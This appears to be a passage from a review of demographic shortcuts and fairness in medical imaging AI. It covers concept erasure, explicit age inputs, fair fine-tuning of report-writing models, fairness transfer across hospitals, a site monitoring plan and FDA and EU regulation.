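Here μ is the average of the features x. W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out, P picks out the part linked to the attribute, and W⁻¹ reverses the rescaling.

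After this step, each feature has the same average in every group, and so does any weighted sum of the features. On the data used to fit the formula, no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess.

A nonlinear classifier can still predict a patient's age group when a feature has the same average in both groups. Suppose a feature is always 0 in old patients, and is −1 in half of the young patients and +1 in the rest. Both groups average 0, but the square of the feature is 0 for every old patient and 1 for every young patient.

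The guarantee can also be harmful because, like plain adversarial training, it imposes a form of demographic parity. Where disease rates differ between groups, a linear disease score can meet that requirement only by discarding or offsetting signs of disease.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The attribute was the presence of a chest drain, rather than age or sex. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the X-rays with a drain and 11% of those without. The study compared ordinary erasure with a version that, like class-conditional adversarial training, removes only differences between patients with the same diagnosis. The table gives AUROCs on new patients.

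| Task | Original features | Ordinary erasure | Erasure within diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a drain among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Telling undrained collapsed lungs from healthy, undrained ones, linear classifier | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

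Both methods left much of the information about drains in the features. Testing a linear probe on the fitting data would not have revealed this, because ordinary erasure always reduces the probe's AUROC on those data to exactly 0.5. Erasing within diagnoses harmed the linear disease classifier much less than ordinary erasure did.

The last row matters most for a drain shortcut because a correction should help patients without drains. Both methods made the linear classifier worse at detecting disease in these patients. He and colleagues wanted to protect privacy rather than improve diagnosis, but their result is a reason not to use erasure routinely.

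Erasure requires the model's features and a sample with attribute labels. Erasing within each diagnosis also requires diagnosis labels. How well erasure works is limited by the number of patients with the rarest combination of attribute and diagnosis. In this study, each estimate of the drain's direction in patients without a collapsed lung used only about 100 X-rays. Developers should check the result on new patients by running a nonlinear probe within each diagnosis and measuring the disease AUROC for atypical patients.

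### Supplying age or sex openly

A team that accepts age as a risk factor can give the model the patient's recorded age instead of leaving it to infer age from the scan. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, show when this makes predictions more stable. By Bayes' rule,

P(disease | scan, age) ∝ P(scan | disease, age) × P(disease | age)

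Neither term on the right depends on how many patients are old, so the best predictions from scan and age stay the same at a new hospital that differs only in having older patients. Predictions from the scan alone can become wrong there, because they depend partly on how likely a patient with that scan is to be old. The advantage of including age disappears if the scan reveals age perfectly.

The argument fails if the link between age and disease itself changes, as it does at the second hospital in the old/young example. Blaas and colleagues simulated an unstable, non-causal link and found that neither kind of model was reliable and that adding the attribute could make results worse.

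They also tested the idea on 21,837 ECGs, increasing the over-74s' share of test recordings from 25% to as much as 90%. Supplying age did not lower the AUROC, but the gains were small and varied between diagnoses. In the newer heart attack study by Nyström and colleagues, adding recorded age and sex helped the best network only when it had not been pretrained on age.

A more practical advantage is that a hospital can correct for a change in prevalence. If a model's risks are accurate within each age group and the disease looks the same at the new hospital, then

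new odds = model's odds × (new odds of disease at that age / old odds of disease at that age)

At the second hospital in the example, the disease affects 25% of young patients instead of 10%, so their odds of disease are three times as high. For a young patient with the finding, tripling the odds from 40:90 to 120:90 raises the predicted risk from 31% to the correct 57%. For an old patient with the finding, the same formula lowers the predicted risk from 73% to 57%. The correction works even for a purchased model that infers age from the scan, provided the hospital knows its patients' ages and the disease rate at each age.

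A network that is given a patient's age can still infer age from the image, so changing the recorded age while keeping the scan fixed may reveal only part of age's effect on the prediction. If the correction fails, predicted risks will no longer match actual disease rates in some age groups.

### Fine-tuning models that write reports

Vision-language models, which can describe a scan in words, are especially expensive to retrain. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, freeze most of such a model and train small added sets of weights, called adapters, along with the layer that connects the image to the language model. During training, a small classifier learns to predict age, race and gender from the model's internal features. The adapters learn to write accurate reports while reducing

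average log φ(a | own features) − average log φ(a | another patient's features)

Here φ is the probability that the classifier assigns to a patient's true attribute, a. The difference is zero if a patient's own features predict the attribute no better than another patient's features do.

The table shows results on MIMIC-CXR for GREEN, a score out of 100 that penalises clinically important errors in a report. Each gap is the difference between the best and worst groups' scores. LLaVA-Rad is a medical model without a fairness penalty, and Qwen2.5-7B is a general-purpose one.

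| Model | Overall score | Race gap | Age gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 35.8 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 |
| FairLLaVA | 34.3 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| Adversarial training | 9.4 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 0.3 |

FairLLaVA had smaller age and gender gaps than LLaVA-Rad but a larger race gap, and its reports were slightly lower in quality. On another score, which compares the findings named in the reports, all three gaps shrank, and the race gap fell from 6.2 to 3.5. The racial comparisons are uncertain because some groups in the test data were very small. On PadChest, the age gap in GREEN fell only from 31.5 to 30.5.

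Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest gaps for race and age, but its reports are poor for everyone. Bhosale and colleagues warn that a uniformly weak model can look fair, so they divide the overall score by one plus the gap. This combined measure can still rank a weak model higher. For race, Qwen2.5-7B gets 5.6 and FairLLaVA only 3.1. A model that scored 10 for every group would get 10, while one whose group scores ranged from 33 to 36 would get less than 9, although its reports would be far better for every group. Developers should therefore look at each group's score as well as the gap.

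The method requires demographic labels during training but not in use. A failure could appear as lower scores for every group, or as a gap between groups that narrows on one measure and widens on another. Developers should also repeat the tests for reliance after fine-tuning, since ordinary fine-tuning made Sharma's glaucoma model rely more on an age shortcut.

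## Checking the model at new hospitals and over time

A model tested and corrected at one hospital may still be unfair at another, and few studies check for this. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of models that recognise standard views in fetal ultrasound scans. Only 27 tested a model on data from a centre not used in its training, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven compared accuracy across maternal characteristics such as ethnicity, and five of these found gaps of more than five points. None had set a limit for such gaps in advance.

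### Fair at home, less fair elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR. Each model had one of four tasks: detecting fluid around the lungs, detecting an enlarged heart, detecting a collapsed lung, or identifying X-rays with nothing wrong. For each task, the researchers considered age, race, sex, and race and sex combined. They compared standard training with resampling, group DRO, both forms of adversarial training and a method that averages a model's weights during training. They then tested the models on five other X-ray collections, whose patients differ considerably.

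| Collection | Location | Images | Aged 80 or over | Fluid around the lungs | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 15.1% | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 16.0% | 38.6% | 12.1% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 0.9% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | 0.9% | No label | No label |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 22.6% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
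| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 5.1% | 7.5% | 22.6% |

The researchers measured the errors most likely to delay treatment, which were missed disease in the first three tasks and ill patients classified as healthy in the fourth. With standard training, the gap in error rates between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over reached 30 percentage points. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations of task and attribute for which the paper gives figures. Gupta and colleagues later found no such pattern in a newer model.

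Correction worked well on new patients from the home hospital. When models were trained in the standard way to detect an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by 20 points between the youngest and oldest groups. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap with little change in AUROC. But among models that identified healthy X-rays, smaller gaps in error rates between groups went with larger gaps in calibration (the correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race). The models with more equal error rates also had lower average precision and F1 scores, which measure how well a model picks out the cases it is meant to detect.

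A model's AUROC at home predicted its AUROC on the outside data well, but its fairness at home did not reliably predict its fairness there. Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between home and outside fairness gaps for each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute. It was negative in five, meaning that models that were fairer at home tended to be less fair outside, and positive but below 0.5 in three more. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for fluid with age to −0.50 for collapsed lung with race and sex combined.

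### Choosing a model without outside data

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it, so Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing a model using only home data. They first discarded models whose AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best model with standard training. They then measured how much larger each chosen model's outside gap was than the smallest gap any of the models achieved on the same outside data. They repeated this for 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute.

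Choosing the model whose features revealed the attribute least led to smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the model that was fairest at the original hospitals. A separate comparison used the model from each training method that was fairest at the original hospitals. Among these, models trained with adversarial training, which teaches a network to hide the attribute, had the smallest average gap at new hospitals. This is compatible with Jones and colleagues' proof that removing group information can help when the link between attribute and disease changes.

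The evidence is weaker than the published p-values suggest. One is about 10⁻⁹⁴, which is too small to come from 42 comparisons. The test seems to have treated 1,000 random resamples of the same results as independent observations. CheXpert was also the only outside dataset with race labels, so the findings about race depend on a single transfer from one US hospital to another. Choosing the model that encodes sensitive attributes most weakly is a sensible default for a developer with no outside data, but it does not replace testing at the new hospital.

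### Which group the move affects

Yang and colleagues also split the gap at a new hospital into parts. For women and men, the calculation is

gap at new hospital = gap at home + change for women − change for men

They applied this to a model trained on CheXpert to identify healthy X-rays and then tested on MIMIC-CXR. A false positive here is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy. At home, the gap between women and men was −0.1 percentage points, which was not significant. On MIMIC-CXR, the false positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the new gap should be

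−0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0 points

The paper reports 3.2. Rounding could explain the difference, or the home gap may have the wrong sign, since +0.1 would give exactly 3.2. Either way, nearly all of the new gap arose because the model's performance deteriorated more for women. Equalising error rates further at Stanford could not have removed it, because the gap there was already close to zero.

The calculation shows which group the move harmed most, but not why. The women at the new hospital might have different diseases, or their scores might have shifted relative to the cutoff.

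### When several things change at once

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) looked for the causes of such failures. They trained a model to recognise skin conditions from 12,024 cases seen by a US teledermatology service, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The table shows how often the right condition was among the model's top three suggestions.

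| Age | US | Colombia | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | −6.7 |
| 30 to 44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | −8.2 |
| 45 to 64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | −14.2 |
| 65 to 89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | −18.9 |

The largest gap between age groups grew from 1.05 to 12.86 points. The Colombian data also included 544 children. The model had trained only on adults, but it was right for 85% of the children, a higher share than for any adult group. This pattern would have been hard to predict from the US results.

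Schrouff and colleagues show that, in theory, a gap in equalized odds stays the same at a new site if patients with the same diagnosis, age and sex produce the same kinds of image at both sites. This is true even if the new site has older patients or more disease, but the images may differ if it uses a different camera, and the gap can then change.

To find out what had changed, the researchers drew a causal diagram in which age and sex affect the diagnosis, and all three affect the image. They then tested whether each variable differed between the two countries after adjusting for its causes. To compare diagnoses, they weighted the patients so that age and sex matched, then compared how common each condition was. To compare images, they also matched the diagnoses and used a model's predictions as a summary of each image. They found that the Colombian patients were older, three conditions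 differed in frequency among patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed among patients of the same age, sex and diagnosis.

Fairness can also fail to transfer between units of the same hospital. In a second experiment, Schrouff and colleagues used records from general intensive care units to predict which patients would stay longer than three days, then applied the model to the same hospital's cardiac units. Accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups in both, but predictions for patients aged 45 to 64 were among the least accurate in the general units and among the most accurate in the cardiac units. When the researchers adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates by age in the general units, the accuracy gap there fell to 0.8 points but rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units. The likely cause was a difference in patients' reasons for admission, which affect almost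 everything else in the record and were not available to the model.

These tests need labelled cases from the new site, and with few cases they can miss a real change. They also depend on the causal diagram being right. They are most useful for ruling out a remedy. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a sepsis model that fails at a hospital with different monitoring equipment. Reweighting the patients does not help, because the hospital needs to recalibrate its measurements.

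### Estimating outside performance by shuffling

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate a model's performance elsewhere without any outside data. It has four steps:

1. Train and test a model in the usual way, and record its AUROC.
2. Shuffle the contents of every case at random, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the letters and words of a note. This destroys anatomy and meaning but keeps overall properties such as the proportion of dark pixels.
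3. Train and test a second model on the shuffled data.
4. Subtract the second model's advantage over chance from the first model's AUROC.

The estimate is therefore

estimated outside AUROC = ordinary AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5

The researchers assume that whatever a model can learn from shuffled data reflects the scanner or department rather than the disease, and will not help elsewhere. They tested the method on 13 datasets with 207,487 patients. The table gives some of the results, which can differ by 0.01 from the values the formula gives because of rounding.

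| Task | Ordinary AUROC | Shuffled AUROC | Estimate | Actual outside AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 on X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Scarring lung disease on CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart conditions on ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
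| Readmission from discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On average, the ordinary AUROC was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. Because high and low estimates partly cancel in that average, the estimate was typically off by slightly more, about 0.05 in either direction. The ECG estimate was much too low, and for models trained on CheXpert the ordinary AUROC was more accurate than the estimate. Combining two X-ray collections did not solve the problem, since a model trained on shuffled images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert together still had an AUROC of 0.61.

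The method can overstate how much the original model relied on the unwanted cues, as can Chaibub Neto and colleagues' shuffling of diagnoses. Disease can also change the overall brightness of an image, and then the formula subtracts real evidence. A shortcut that depends on shape or position can go undetected. Ong Ly and colleagues point out that sex affects both body size and disease rates, so the shuffled model may pick up some demographic shortcuts, but the method can't separate these from the effects of a scanner. It also gives the same AUROC for every new hospital and doesn't measure gaps between groups. A developer can use it as an early warning, especially when the shuffled AUROC is far above 0.5.

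### Measuring the gap at each site

Some of the evidence on transfer mixes differences between racial groups with differences between hospitals. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant racial difference in AUROC within either of their two hospitals, but when they pooled patients from several hospitals, they found a significant difference in 40 of the 117 models. The racial groups came from the hospitals in different proportions, so the pooled comparison was partly a comparison of hospitals.

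Yang and colleagues merged their five outside collections for most of their tests. People aged 80 or over make up 23% of PadChest but only 1% of the NIH collection, so some of the gaps between age groups in the merged data may be differences between the hospitals in Alicante (PadChest) and Bethesda (NIH). Merging does not explain the failures that Schrouff and colleagues found, because each of their tests used a single new setting.

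Lotfinia and colleagues also show that a hospital can easily find a gap that does not exist. When they assigned race to patients at random, tests that counted images instead of patients showed a statistically significant difference in false positive rates 52% of the time. Tests that resampled whole patients did so 5% of the time, which is the expected rate.

Age needs separate attention because it can distort other comparisons. Among patients of similar age, most of the differences between health insurance groups were no longer significant. Age was also harder to deal with than race. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by age in 64 of the 117 models, so changing the cutoff would not be enough to make those models work equally well for all ages.

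### A monitoring plan

The written specification for the hypothetical glaucoma model lists four clinics and allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points between age groups in either error rate. Each clinic could monitor that gap. It should first run the model silently, recording the predictions without showing them to doctors, and then keep checking the model once doctors are using it.

| What to check | How | When to retest |
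|---|---|---|
| Error rates by age group | True and false positive rates at the referral cutoff, with 95% confidence intervals based on patients | The estimated gap exceeds 5 points |
| Calibration by age group | Average predicted risk against the share who have glaucoma | The difference moves clearly away from its value in the silent run |
| Prevalence and patient mix | Glaucoma rate at each age, ages of patients and sources of referral | Any of these departs clearly from the specification |
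| Risk scores | Average score and share of patients flagged, by age group and camera | A sudden change, even before diagnoses are available |
| Equipment, software and definitions | A log kept by the clinic | Every change, before the model is used with it |

If an estimated gap exceeds 5 points but its confidence interval extends below 5, the clinic should collect more cases. If the whole interval lies above 5 points, the clinic should stop using the model for the affected group until it has found the cause.

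Small gaps take a long time to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true positive rates of 80% and 75%, a clinic needs about 1,100 people with glaucoma in each age group. If 2% of its patients under 60 have the disease, it must examine about 55,000 of them. To detect a difference between 80% and 60%, it needs only about 80 cases in each group, or 4,000 patients under 60. Clinics can therefore detect a serious failure fairly quickly, but to enforce a 5-point limit they may need to pool evidence over several years or combine estimates made separately at each site.

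Clinics also need to look for cases the model misses. If doctors examine only the patients it flags, they will not find most of these cases, and the true positive rate will look close to 100%. Clinics can avoid this by fully examining a random sample of unflagged patients.

Calibration has to be checked within each group because errors in different groups can cancel out. At the second hospital in the old/young example, 25% of each age group is ill. The model that uses age predicts an average risk of 35% for old patients and 13% for young ones, yet its overall average of 24% is close to the true 25%. A model that ignores age is usually miscalibrated by age from the start, so the plan is to look for a change in calibration within each group since the silent run.

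The log matters because the data can change even when the patients stay the same. Butler and colleagues mention updates to imaging software and the 2016 redefinition of sepsis, which changed who counted as having it. A wider screening programme can have a similar effect by bringing in people at an earlier stage of disease. After any such change, the clinic can use Yang and colleagues' calculation to see which group it affected, then repeat the tests for reliance on age before choosing a remedy.

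### What regulators require

In 2024, Yang and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require developers to test medical AI on outside data. The agency has since moved towards recommending such tests. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, developers should validate performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor devices for drift after release.

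That document was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA has finalised a related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In such a plan, a developer describes in advance how it will modify a device and assess each modification, so the plan is a good place to commit to retesting by group. But the FDA's guidance creates no legally enforceable responsibilities, according to an agency statement quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to evaluate devices based on generative AI and monitor them in use.

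In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied this to tools that support decisions about patients. As issued, it required hospitals, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these attributes as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. It did not set a maximum gap between groups or prescribe a test. A hospital that only checks the list of inputs could overlook an X-ray model that infers age and sex from the image.

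The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body. Developers of such systems must examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, report performance for particular groups where appropriate, and monitor the system after release. These duties were not yet in force for medical devices in December 2026. The Act as adopted applies them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028.
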